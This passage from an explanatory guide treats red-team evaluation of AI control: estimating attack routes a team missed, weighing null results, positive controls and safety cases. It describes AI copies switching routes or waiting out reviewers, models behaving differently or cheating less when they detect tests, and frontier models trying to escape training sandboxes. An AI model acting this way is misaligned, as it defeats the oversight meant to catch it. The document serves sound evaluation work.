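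Detection can also justify a lower share. Suppose 100 copies try the blocked route, and staff catch 80 and shut them down. The remaining 20 switch to the route that works 10% of the time, so the expected number of successes is two. The lower share is justified only if the copies try the blocked route first. A system that has read about the safeguard in the company's code can go straight to the next route, which brings the expected number of successes back to 10. The developer therefore needs evidence about how often staff catch attempts on the blocked route and what the system could know about the safeguard beforehand.

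Enders tells Bocchino that cutting off terrorists' money, weapons and recruits works better than protecting particular targets, because it hampers every type of attack. In an AI system, a safeguard at a point that many attack routes share similarly hampers all of them, so the developer depends less on guessing the switching share.

Waiting is harder to rule out. In the crime evaluations, researchers found signs that offenders had switched to another time in 11 of the 31 examinations where they checked, the highest rate for any type of switch. An AI system that does nothing after a block may have given up, or it may be waiting for a reviewer to go on holiday or for the company to grant it more access. Evaluators can't tell which from a week-long test, so a week without further attacks is poor evidence that the switching share is low.

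## Estimate which routes the red team has missed

Predicting how well a blocked attacker would do on its next route requires that route's success rate, which a red team can measure only if it has found the route. But the team can roughly estimate how many routes it missed from the ones it found and how often it found each. Ecologists have worked for decades on the similar problem of estimating how many species a forest survey missed.

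### From insects to attacks

An ecologist who sets traps in a rain forest catches some species hundreds of times and others only once. More trapping will probably find few new species if almost every species has already turned up many times, but if half of them have turned up only once, the traps have probably missed many more.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the ecologists' methods to fuzzing, a kind of automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures. Each input corresponds to a trapped insect, and the path it takes through the program's code corresponds to a species. Böhme hypothesizes that the rare species already found hold almost all the available information about the species not yet found. In a control evaluation, a successful attack corresponds to the insect and its route to the species.

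Suppose a red team makes 40 successful attacks, which fall into 12 classes, one for each route. Four classes appear once, two appear twice, and the other six account for the remaining 32 attacks. Write $n$ for the number of successful attacks, $f_1$ for the number of classes that appear once and $f_2$ for the number that appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success belongs to a new class is

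$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{4}{40} = 10\%.$$

To see why, imagine shuffling the 40 attacks and asking whether the last one belongs to a class that is absent from the other 39. It does only if its class appears once, and the chance of that is 4 in 40. The chance that a 41st attack belongs to a new class is almost the same. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) recounts that I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while trying to break Germany's Enigma ciphers.

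The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives the number of classes:

$$\hat{S} = 12 + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2} = 12 + \frac{4^2}{2 \times 2} = 16.$$

The fraction comes from a simple model in which $K$ rare classes each turn up at random, $\lambda$ times on average. About $Ke^{-\lambda}$ of them never appear, $K\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ appear once and $K\lambda^2 e^{-\lambda}/2$ appear twice. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first. If some rare classes are rarer than others, the true number of missing classes tends to be higher than the formula gives, so Böhme describes Chao1 as a practical lower bound. The red team's 40 successes point to at least 16 classes, so it has found at most about three-quarters of them.

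### How far to trust 40 attacks

Both estimates are rough with only 40 attacks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the Good–Turing method to the facts in a model's training data, bounds the method's error for any mix of classes. For 40 attacks and 95% confidence, the bound is 83 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. The typical error is much smaller, but lowering the bound to ten points would take about 2,600 successful attacks.

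Chao1 is just as sensitive. If one of the two classes that appeared twice had appeared a third time, $f_2$ would be 1 and the estimate would rise from 16 to 20. A variant that corrects for small counts gives 14 for the original data. These data support only the conclusion that the team has probably missed several classes.

The estimates depend even more on how evaluators sort the attacks. If they split a class that appeared six times into six variants that each appeared once, the Good–Turing estimate rises from 10% to 25% and the Chao1 estimate from 16 to 42, even though the attacks are the same. This is another reason to decide what counts as a separate route before the test starts.

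The 10% is also not a measure of risk, because it describes how the red team searches. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, use the same fraction to estimate how many users of a new program will meet a bug that its testers missed. They point out that its meaning depends on who does the sampling: it describes ordinary users if they report the bugs, but only the fuzzer if a fuzzer finds them. The four missing classes would together make up about 10% of the red team's successes, or 2.5% each, but a class may be rare because the team seldom tries it. In the worked example, route D succeeded 30% of the time, but it would have been very rare in the records of a team that preferred A.

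Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the fraction an upper bound. This holds on average but not reliably in a single sample, which is all a developer with one red team has. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29% and the true figure 28%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of individual samples.

### Two teams and their overlap

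If two red teams search for routes separately, evaluators can use the overlap between the routes they find to estimate how many both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. Software engineers have used the overlap between the defects found by independent code inspectors to estimate how many defects remain.

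Suppose the first team finds 8 routes, the second finds 9, and 6 of these are the same. The second team found 6 of the first team's 8, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the routes there are, its 9 routes are 75% of 12:

$$\frac{8 \times 9}{6} = 12.$$

Together the teams know $8 + 9 - 6 = 11$ routes, so they have missed about one. If the overlap were 5, they would know 12 of about 14 routes, and if it were 7, they would know 10 of about 10.

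The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that a route which is easy for one team isn't especially easy for the other. Real routes differ in difficulty, and that alone can make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 16 routes, 6 of them so obvious that every team finds them. The first team also finds 2 of the 10 hard routes, and the second finds 3. If each team finds its hard routes at random, there is almost an even chance that they share none of them. In that case the counts are again 8, 9 and 6 and the estimate is again 12, but the teams have missed five routes instead of one.

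Shared habits make the error worse. Suppose 20 routes exist, but neither team would ever consider 10 of them because both trained in the same place. If the teams find 8 and 9 of the other 10, they will have about 7 in common. The estimated total will then be about 10, so the teams will appear to have found every route when they have found only about half.

The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide the routes between them to save time, they find fewer of the same routes and the estimate rises sharply. If they find none of the same routes, the formula divides by zero. Evaluators who use it therefore have to let both teams search the whole map without sharing their findings.

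### What an adaptive search does to the estimates

Both estimates for a single team assume that each attack is an independent draw and that the chance of drawing each class stays constant. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, warn that these assumptions may not be reasonable even when fuzzing real programs. They are much less reasonable for a red team, which is supposed to learn from its earlier attacks.

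Two teams may find the same 12 routes and still get Good–Turing estimates of 0% and 100%, depending on whether they repeat their successes. If one team repeats every success twice to confirm it, no class appears only once, so its estimate is 0% and its search looks complete. If the other team has orders never to repeat a success, every class appears once, so its estimate is 100%.

The Go experiments have the same problem. With 16 cyclic attackers and one gift attacker, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attacker is a new kind would be 1 in 17, or about 6%. But nine of the 17 attackers came from a single series, so the 17 draws are far from independent.

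Counting whole campaigns helps with this. Each campaign contributes a list of the routes it found, however often it used each. If ten campaigns find 12 routes between them, of which 4 turn up in one campaign only and 2 turn up in exactly two, a version of Chao's formula for such lists gives

$$12 + \frac{9}{10} \times \frac{4^2}{2 \times 2} = 15.6.$$

Repeated attacks on a route within a campaign no longer count. Evaluators can also include every route that a campaign attacked competently, even if the attack failed, which comes closer to measuring coverage. Ten campaigns by people with the same training would still overlap too much.

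As a further check, Liyanage and colleagues propose grouping the data in different ways, such as by quarter-hour and by hour. If the estimated total changes a lot, it is unreliable. Their paper is a registered report, which sets out a test before anyone runs it, so they don't yet know how well the check works.

Ecologists sometimes search adaptively too, for example by looking harder wherever they have just found something, and they have ways to correct for it afterwards. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) argues that testers need similar corrections, and adds that testers have an advantage over ecologists, because they can compare predictions with results while the search is still going on. For the 40 attacks, evaluators could use a formula from *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which estimates how much a language model knows but has not yet expressed. With only the first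 two counts, it predicts that another 40 successes will bring

$$0.75 f_1 - 0.25 f_2 = 3 - 0.5 = 2.5$$

new classes. If the team then finds eight, the assumptions have failed badly, and nobody should trust the estimated total either.

### Fixes and routes that leave no trace

After a fix closes one attack route, the red team moves to routes that rarely appeared in the record before, so the old frequencies no longer apply. Evaluators therefore have to restart their count of how often each route appears for each frozen version of the system.

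Some bugs hide others, because a user stopped by the first bug never reaches the second. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that the estimate already covers the hidden bugs, since nobody can meet them without first reaching the bug that hides them. The argument works when testers haven't found that first bug. But if the developer fixes a known bug that stopped half of all users, up to half of all users could then meet a new bug behind it, and the number of bugs reported once doesn't reflect this risk. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas do limit each estimate to the software as it stood at the time.

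The estimators can't account for routes the red team has no chance of finding. A fuzzer can't reach some code however long it runs, because of how its operators set it up, and the estimators cover only what it could eventually reach. Likewise, a red team with no one who understands the company's backup system may never attack through it, and the team's rare finds give no information about that route. Chao herself thought in 1984 that a single best estimate of the total was unreasonable, because any number of extremely rare species can fit into the remaining probability. Only the map of routes, or somebody who thinks differently, can reveal a route the team would otherwise never find.

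### How well the estimators did in fuzzing

These methods are far more likely to work for fuzzing than for red teaming, because a fuzzer makes millions of attempts and a computer determines unambiguously which code each attempt reached.

In Böhme's first results, which covered six programs with ten runs each, the estimated number of paths came within 10% of the estimator's own 100-hour answer inside 12 hours for four programs and inside 48 hours for the other two. This is encouraging, but it mostly shows that the estimates settled down, since they were compared only with a later estimate. One program still appeared to be 93% explored after 48 hours but 89% after 100, because the additional paths had raised the estimated total. On another program, one run seemed to level off at about 2,000 paths and then jumped to about 2,500.

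In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) compared seven estimators. On five small programs, where they could determine the true total, six estimators came within 15% of it on average after an initial period. They also ran the fuzzer for a week on six real programs. The table gives the number of blocks of code reached, averaged over 30 runs.

| Program | Reached after a day | Range of the seven estimates after a day | Reached after a week |
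|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362–17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,439–7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,004–4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782–3,105 | 3,056 |

In five of the six programs, the fuzzer later reached more blocks than any estimator had predicted. Liyanage and colleagues call these estimates "false peaks", after the points on a mountain that climbers mistake for the summit. For gif2png and jsoncpp, all seven estimators wrongly indicated after a day that nothing was left to find. The estimators all use the same counts of rare classes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

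Adaptive search can't fully explain why early estimates mislead. Liyanage and colleagues also drew random samples from the frequencies they had recorded, so the draws were independent and the true total was known. The estimates still contained no useful information about the total until the sample was within roughly a factor of ten of the size needed to reach it.

Later work hasn't solved the problem. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed rule for when to start trusting an estimate, which is when the number of classes seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. The 40 attacks haven't reached that point, with four classes seen once and two seen twice. The paper sets out a test of the rule but doesn't yet report results. *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable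 Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) compares six statistical models of how discoveries accumulate, and the one that fitted the data best gave no better estimates of the total.

The two 2026 papers describe different errors. One says that earlier tests found estimates systematically too low, and the other says that existing estimators often give totals that are too high. A developer therefore can't fix an estimate by multiplying it by a standard correction. An estimate that no routes are missing is a poor reason to stop searching, but an estimate that many are missing is a good reason to continue, since the developer loses only some time if it's wrong.

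### Success and breadth in 400 automated attacks

Choosing a red team, or a model to act as one, by its success rate can be a mistake, though evaluators often do it. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) shows why. In March 2026, Erdem ran four AI models 100 times each against the same deliberately vulnerable server, which had three known weaknesses. Every model had the same instructions and up to 25 turns. Erdem counted a run as a full success if the model exploited all three weaknesses. He also counted the distinct paths, meaning the different sequences of stages the attacks followed.

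| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Distinct paths in 100 runs | Average steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 | 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | 24 |
| qwen2.5-coder 14B | 25 | 69 | 12 |

The most successful model took about half as many distinct paths as GPT-4o-mini, which fully succeeded in 56 runs. A red team can have a high success rate without trying many different paths, and vice versa.

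Claude's figures should be interpreted cautiously. Overloaded servers at its provider cut short 39 of its runs, which Erdem mistook for refusals in an earlier draft. Its randomness setting also accidentally differed from that of the other three models, so he doesn't compare its variety with theirs.

A path here is also much narrower than a route. The server had only three weaknesses, so the 98 paths are different ways of attacking the same three weaknesses. Good–Turing would give about a 96% chance that GPT-4o-mini's next run takes a new path, which would be alarming if each path were a separate route. GPT-4o-mini also took more steps, which gave its runs more chances to differ. Erdem's software nudged every model onward when it got stuck.

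One difference between the models looks more like a difference in routes. Qwen carried a discovery from one service to another in 57% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49%, while Gemini and Claude never did. An evaluator who had picked Gemini for its success rate would have missed this behavior. But the models didn't all keep the same amount of earlier conversation, which may explain part of the gap.

The instructions also seem to have narrowed the search. They listed the stages in an order that Gemini and Claude mostly followed, while the other two models usually started at a different stage. Evaluators who want a broad search should therefore be wary of suggesting an order.

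This is one preprint by one researcher, on one server, with models well behind the strongest of 2026, so the figures don't indicate what a current model would do. They are still a reason to publish both numbers. Erdem suggests using a reliable model to confirm known weaknesses and a more varied model to look for new ones.

In fuzzing, breadth and success tend to go together. Böhme (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs and found a very strong correlation between the amount of code covered and the number of bugs found. A fuzzer that covers more code is more likely to reach an unknown bug. Erdem's models had only three weaknesses to find, so extra breadth could hardly raise their scores.

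### Ways to widen the search

A developer who suspects that the red team has missed routes can bring in different models, hire an outside team, reward novelty or assign routes in advance. Nobody seems to have compared these four options directly in a control evaluation, so the case for each rests mostly on reasoning.

Using different models is usually the cheapest way to get several searchers. Each model can run many times, and Erdem's results suggest that different models start their searches in different places even with identical instructions. But many models are trained on much the same text and may share blind spots, and if they all work inside the same software, they also share its limits. Evaluators should check how much the routes found by each model overlap before counting three models as three independent searchers.

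An outside team can bring experience that nobody in the company has, so it has the best chance of finding a route that insiders would never consider. But it costs more, needs time to learn the system, and may have to see confidential designs. Someone who has investigated fraud or run the company's servers may find more than another specialist in AI attacks.

Rewarding novelty discourages red teams from merely polishing the first attack that works. Many fuzzers already do this by saving inputs that reach new code and building further inputs from them, which usually covers a program faster than a purely random search. The reward should depend on which safeguards the attack had to pass, because fifty rewordings of one attack are easier to produce than one new route. However, rewarding novelty also fills the record with attack classes that appear only once, which makes estimates of the missed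 routes unreliable.

Of the four approaches, only assigning routes in advance ensures that somebody tries every route on the map, including the dull ones. If D is on the map, a team told to spend three days on D will at least test it. But nobody can assign a route that isn't on the map, and a team with a fixed assignment can't follow up a surprise elsewhere.

It makes sense to let separate teams search freely first, then estimate what they have missed, and only then assign the routes that nobody tried. Rewards for new routes can start at the same stage. Introducing assignments or rewards earlier would distort the estimate.

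*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* gives a way to divide the remaining effort among several searchers. The method estimates each searcher's chance of finding something new on its next attempt, then picks the searcher with the highest chance. Suppose one model has succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts, and 2 of its routes have appeared only once. Another has succeeded in 15 of 100, and 6 of its routes have appeared only once. The estimated chances are 2% and 6%, so the next attempt should go to the second model, even though it has succeeded less often. The usual warnings about adaptive search apply, but the estimate is probably a better rough guide to where to spend another week than the success rate.

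### Signs of a narrow search in a report

Readers should look for a table that lists the number of competent attempts and successes on each route. If 38 of 40 successes used one route, the team may have done little to look for others.

The timing of the discoveries also helps show whether the team has missed any classes. If it found 7 of its 12 classes in the first ten successes, 3 in the next ten, and 1 in each ten after that, the search was slowing down, though the jump in Böhme's results shows that discoveries can suddenly pick up again. If the team was still finding three new classes in every ten successes when the money ran out, the search was unfinished.

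Readers can also check who searched and how. Repeated runs of one model with the same instructions all search from a single point of view. If every run opens with the same move, the instructions may have suggested it. If two teams report nearly identical routes, they may have found everything or they may have trained together, so the report should include enough about their backgrounds for readers to judge. Notes on routes that the team considered and dropped are a good sign, because a team that never had to drop a route probably tried only routes close to its first ideas.

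## Weigh a result in which no attack succeeded

Even a red team that searches widely may find no attack that works. A successful attack shows that the safeguards can fail, but such a null result is harder to interpret because either good safeguards or a weak red team can produce it.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how often a red team would fail against an unsafe system and against an acceptable one. A campaign succeeds with probability $q_1$ against an unsafe system and $q_0$ against an acceptable one. An acceptable system may still lose occasionally, perhaps because the team had far more time than the real AI system would get, or because a judge wrongly recorded a success.

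Suppose $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1. A campaign then fails against 90% of acceptable systems and 10% of unsafe ones, so a null result is nine times as likely if the system is acceptable. Evaluators who began with even odds should now put the odds at nine to one that the system is acceptable, which lowers the chance that it is unsafe from 50% to 10%.

Kaur expresses this shift in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. A null result carries

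$$\left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right| \text{ bits per independent campaign,}$$

which is $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits in the example. Bits add up when odds multiply, so two null campaigns give 6.34 bits, an 81-fold shift. Kaur calls the number of bits per trial the procedure's discrimination, because it measures how well the procedure tells the two kinds of system apart.

The paper is a July 2026 preprint, and its success rates are illustrative, not measured. But the formula is a standard application of Bayes' rule, and Kaur doesn't claim that the math is new.

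### A red team that breaks everything

The table shows why a red team's success rate, $q_1$, isn't enough to describe it, though developers often use it alone. The rates in the first two rows come from Kaur, and the other two rows use the same formula with different rates.

| Red team | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Bits from one null campaign | Bits from five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually breaks only unsafe systems | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.17 | 15.85 |
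| Breaks nearly everything | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 2.92 |
| Rarely breaks anything | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.24 |
| Breaks nearly everything, but almost never misses an unsafe system | 0.99 | 0.90 | 3.32 | 16.61 |

Although the first two teams have the same success rate against unsafe systems, five null campaigns by the second team provide less evidence than one by the first. The second team's failures are probably due to chance, because it beats acceptable systems almost as often as unsafe ones. If it beat both kinds 90% of the time, its failures would provide no evidence. A red team with an unlimited budget can easily end up in this position, which is another reason to match the budget in scored attempts to the real system.

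The team in the last row is an exception. It beats 90% of acceptable systems, but its rare failures are informative because it fails ten times as often against acceptable systems as against unsafe ones. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio between the two failure rates, not the gap between the two success rates. This team is still a problem for the developer, because a single campaign would wrongly reject nine out of ten acceptable systems.

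One campaign in which no attack succeeds can raise the odds that the system is safe by a factor of at most $1/(1-q_1)$, however low $q_0$ is. That limit is 10 for a team that finds 90% of unsafe systems and 2 for a team that finds half of them.

### Count campaigns, not attempts

If an expert makes a hundred attempts, each based on what the last one revealed, they count as one trial, because a single misunderstanding of the system could make them all fail. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting such attempts separately. In the first row of the table, that would turn 3.17 bits into 317, an implausibly high level of certainty.

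Campaigns are independent only if each uses a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the previous one. A new seed may be enough for a program whose results depend mostly on chance, but it won't help if the program misses the same thing every time.

Counting campaigns makes the sample small. With no successes in 520 independent prompts, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the success rate per prompt is below 0.57%. With no successes in five campaigns, they can say only that the success rate per campaign is below 45%, since

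$$1 - 0.05^{1/5} = 0.45.$$

Five null campaigns are therefore impressive only if the evaluators know that the team usually succeeds against unsafe systems.

### Measure the red team on systems with known weaknesses

They can find out with positive controls, which are systems with a known weakness. Suppose the developer of the payment service makes 30 copies of the test environment and plants one weakness in each. The evaluators mix these with unaltered copies and run a fresh campaign on every copy. If they find 27 of the 30 planted weaknesses, their estimate of $q_1$ is 90%.

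According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference systems but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Without that success rate, nobody can tell how much weight to give a result in which no attack succeeded.

The people who plant the weaknesses shouldn't belong to the red team, and the team shouldn't know which copies of the system contain them. The weaknesses also need to be about as hard to find as real ones, because finding an obvious weakness doesn't show that the team could find a subtle one. Old versions of the system that an earlier team broke can serve as ready-made controls, as long as the new team hasn't heard how they were broken.

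Even 30 controls leave $q_1$ quite uncertain. With 27 successes in 30, the evaluators can be 95% confident only that $q_1$ is above 76%. At 76%, with $q_0$ still at 0.1, a null campaign shifts the odds about 3.8-fold instead of ninefold. To show with the same confidence that $q_1$ is at least 90%, the team would have to succeed against 29 controls out of 29. Automated red teams may be able to run this many campaigns, but few developers could afford to have human experts run them.

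The weaknesses should also be on different routes. If all 30 are on routes A and B, the 90% applies only to those routes. Suppose the developer adds ten copies, each with a weakness on route D, and the team finds none of these weaknesses. The overall rate falls to 27 in 40, or 68%, but it is more useful to know that the team misses weaknesses on route D.

A comparison of several real systems can partly replace planted weaknesses. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak models from four companies, tested under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. The two failures make the two null results more credible, because they show that the same procedure can break a model. They don't provide a value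 for $q_1$, because two weak systems are too few and the stronger models may have weaknesses that are much harder to find. The test also concerned misuse by people, so it isn't a control evaluation.

### Routes the team never tries

Kaur's formula assumes that the red team is equally likely to succeed against every unsafe system. One reason to doubt this is that the red team may not try every attack route. The calculation below, which is not from Kaur's paper, extends the formula to untried routes.

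Suppose half of all unsafe systems are open only by routes that the team never tries. The team beats the other half 90% of the time and beats acceptable systems 10% of the time, as before. For one campaign:

1. If the system is unsafe, the chance of a null result is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.55$.
2. If the system is acceptable, the chance is $0.9$.
3. The ratio is $0.9/0.55 = 1.64$, and $\log_2 1.64 = 0.71$ bits.

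The blind spot cuts the evidence from 3.17 bits to 0.71. If the odds start even, the chance that the system is unsafe falls only to 38%, whereas it would fall to 10% without the blind spot.

A second campaign by the same team doesn't help. The chance of two null results is $0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.505$ for an unsafe system and $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for an acceptable one. The ratio is 1.60, or 0.68 bits of evidence from both campaigns together. The second campaign almost eliminates the unsafe systems that the team can break, but these were already unlikely after the first, and it can't rule out the half of unsafe systems that the team can't break.

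The total falls slightly because the example assumes that the team occasionally beats an acceptable system but never beats one whose only weakness is on an untried route. If the team also beat systems of the second kind 10% of the time, one null campaign would give 0.85 bits and two would give 0.98, but no number of campaigns would give more than one bit. The next table uses this more favorable assumption and shows how far null campaigns shift the odds.

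| Unsafe systems open only by untried routes | One campaign | Two | Three | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 81 | 729 | None |
| 1% | 8.3 | 45 | 88 | 100 |
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If $b$ is the share of unsafe systems that can be attacked only by routes the team never tries, a result in which no attack succeeded can raise the odds that a system is safe by at most a factor of $1/b$. A developer who wants more than a 100-fold increase from this team needs grounds to believe that $b$ is below 1%. Estimates of how many routes the team missed give a rough idea of whether that is plausible, but they aren't estimates of $b$, because $b$ is a share of unsafe systems, not of routes.

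Null results from two different teams can shift the odds further than repeated null results from the same team. If a second team covers exactly the routes that the first one ignores, and each runs one campaign, two null results together shift the odds ninefold, compared with just under twofold for two campaigns by the first team.

OpenAI describes a blind spot of this kind in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). When its staff began using a model built for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and restored limited access. Rerunning the old tests more often would presumably not have revealed the failures.

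### Systems that recognise a test

A system that notices the test can cause the same problem. This matters little when the red team supplies the hostile behaviour, but some developers have the AI system, or a closely related one, play the attacker. If half of unsafe systems hold back whenever they detect a test, a campaign that relies on them to attack will always fail, just as it would if their only weakness were on an untried route. One campaign with no successful attacks again provides only 0.71 bits of evidence.

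Kaur points out that if a system holds back on purpose, a value of $q_1$ measured on a positive control is too high, because the control may try harder than the target. More tests may not help, because if the system adopts a single policy once it suspects a test, all the tests together can reveal only as much about its safety as that policy does. This argument applies less to a campaign in which people or other models devise the attacks.

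Recent results suggest that models change their behaviour under test, but not always for the better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

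The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. The test measured whether they respected warnings. Models that guessed this passed 61.3% of the time, while those that thought they were supposed to resist planted instructions passed 22.8% of the time. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong objective shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. Infobae adds that the tests matched real cases only approximately.

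*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), reports a change in the more worrying direction, with the model cheating less when told it was being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but on only 7% after a line was added saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The post describes a few days' work and calls its results very tentative.

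Since the gap can go in either direction, evaluators can't correct for it by marking every result down by a standard amount. They can at least record how often the system mentions a test, and run the positive controls in the same environment as the real campaigns. They should also consider any AI models among the safeguards, because a monitor that recognises a test might catch more attacks than it would in deployment, which would make a null result look better than it should.

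### How much evidence is enough

The evidence a developer needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that releasing an unsafe system costs 100 times as much as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release makes sense only if

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \times 100 \le P(\text{acceptable}) \times 1,$$

so the odds that the system is unsafe have to be 1 to 100 or lower. From even odds, the test result has to shift them 100-fold, which is $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits.

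The required shift is the cost ratio multiplied by the starting odds that the system is unsafe. With a cost ratio of 100, evaluators who start with a 10% chance that the system is unsafe, or odds of 1 to 9, need about an 11-fold shift. If they start with an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, they need a 400-fold shift. A system that another red team broke last month, and that the developer has since repaired, probably warrants a starting chance above 50%.

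At 3.17 bits per campaign, two null results provide slightly less than the required 6.64 bits, and three provide more than enough. A stopping rule that requires two fresh teams in a row to fail would therefore almost meet this standard, if the teams have no blind spot and find 90% of unsafe systems. With the cautious value of 76% from the positive controls, three null results shift the odds only about 53-fold, so the developer needs a fourth. The team that breaks nearly everything would have to fail 12 times to meet the standard.

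A fixed list of prompts can also meet the standard if the harm is common. Kaur considers an unsafe model that does harm on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one that does harm on half as many. Shifting the odds 100-fold toward the acceptable model then takes 915 independent prompts without a failure. If the unsafe model does harm on one prompt in 10,000, and the acceptable one still does harm half as often, it takes 92,097. Kaur concludes that for rare harms, developers should look for sharper tests or other kinds of evidence before they enlarge the list.

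### What the framework can't settle

$q_0$ is hard to estimate because nobody can supply 30 systems that are certain to be acceptable, whereas a developer can measure $q_1$ by planting a weakness. When no estimate of $q_0$ is possible, Kaur suggests using an upper limit, which gives a lower limit on the strength of the evidence. If $q_1$ is 0.9 and the evaluators can argue only that $q_0$ is no higher than 0.5, a campaign with no successful attack shifts the odds at least fivefold. If they can't rule out a $q_0$ of 0.85, it may shift them only 1.5-fold.

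The framework also classifies each system as either unsafe or acceptable, though real systems are safe to varying degrees. $q_1$ depends on which unsafe systems the evaluators consider, since a team that nearly always finds glaring weaknesses may miss most subtle ones. Evaluators can choose the subtlest weakness that would still be unacceptable and measure $q_1$ on controls with a weakness that subtle.

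Experienced reviewers have had trouble putting numbers on evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes six outsiders' review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Like Kaur, two of them asked whether each piece of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They gave no numerical ratios because the numbers would have been subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They found the exercise valuable for examining the evidence but didn't find its outputs directly useful.

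That experience is a good reason not to report "9.51 bits" as if it were a measurement. The arithmetic is more reliable for showing that a result is weak. If even generous values of $q_1$ and $q_0$ give only a fivefold shift when the decision requires a 100-fold one, the result is too weak, and small errors in those values don't change that.

### From a null result to a safety case

Safety cases come from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and AI companies are starting to adopt them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls safety cases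 an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

The guidelines call for repeated red-teaming of sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which models train, using partly trained versions of the new models as attackers. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not use of the finished model. By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases as a process and that teams of its strongest models were continuously trying to escape its containment.

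Suppose 20 of those escape attempts fail. Before the developer can claim in the safety case that the model can't get out, they have to show that the same attackers do escape from a sandbox with a known hole, that the attackers didn't hold back, and that they tried the routes a newer model would try. If one model made all 20 attempts with the same instructions, the developer shouldn't count them as 20 independent trials.

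Some of OpenAI's rules could help expose such gaps. According to 卜's Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, and each of the senior reviewers can veto the run. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run if a new discovery undermines the case. The dissenter could start with the routes on which nobody ran a positive control.

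A null result can't correct a mistake elsewhere in the argument. DeepMind's safety case assumed that a misaligned AI would need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* challenges this assumption with the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm. In 2012, the firm lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes, even though nobody had hidden anything. If severe harm doesn't require stealth, then even perfect evidence that a model lacks stealth doesn't rule out severe harm.

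### What a report has to disclose

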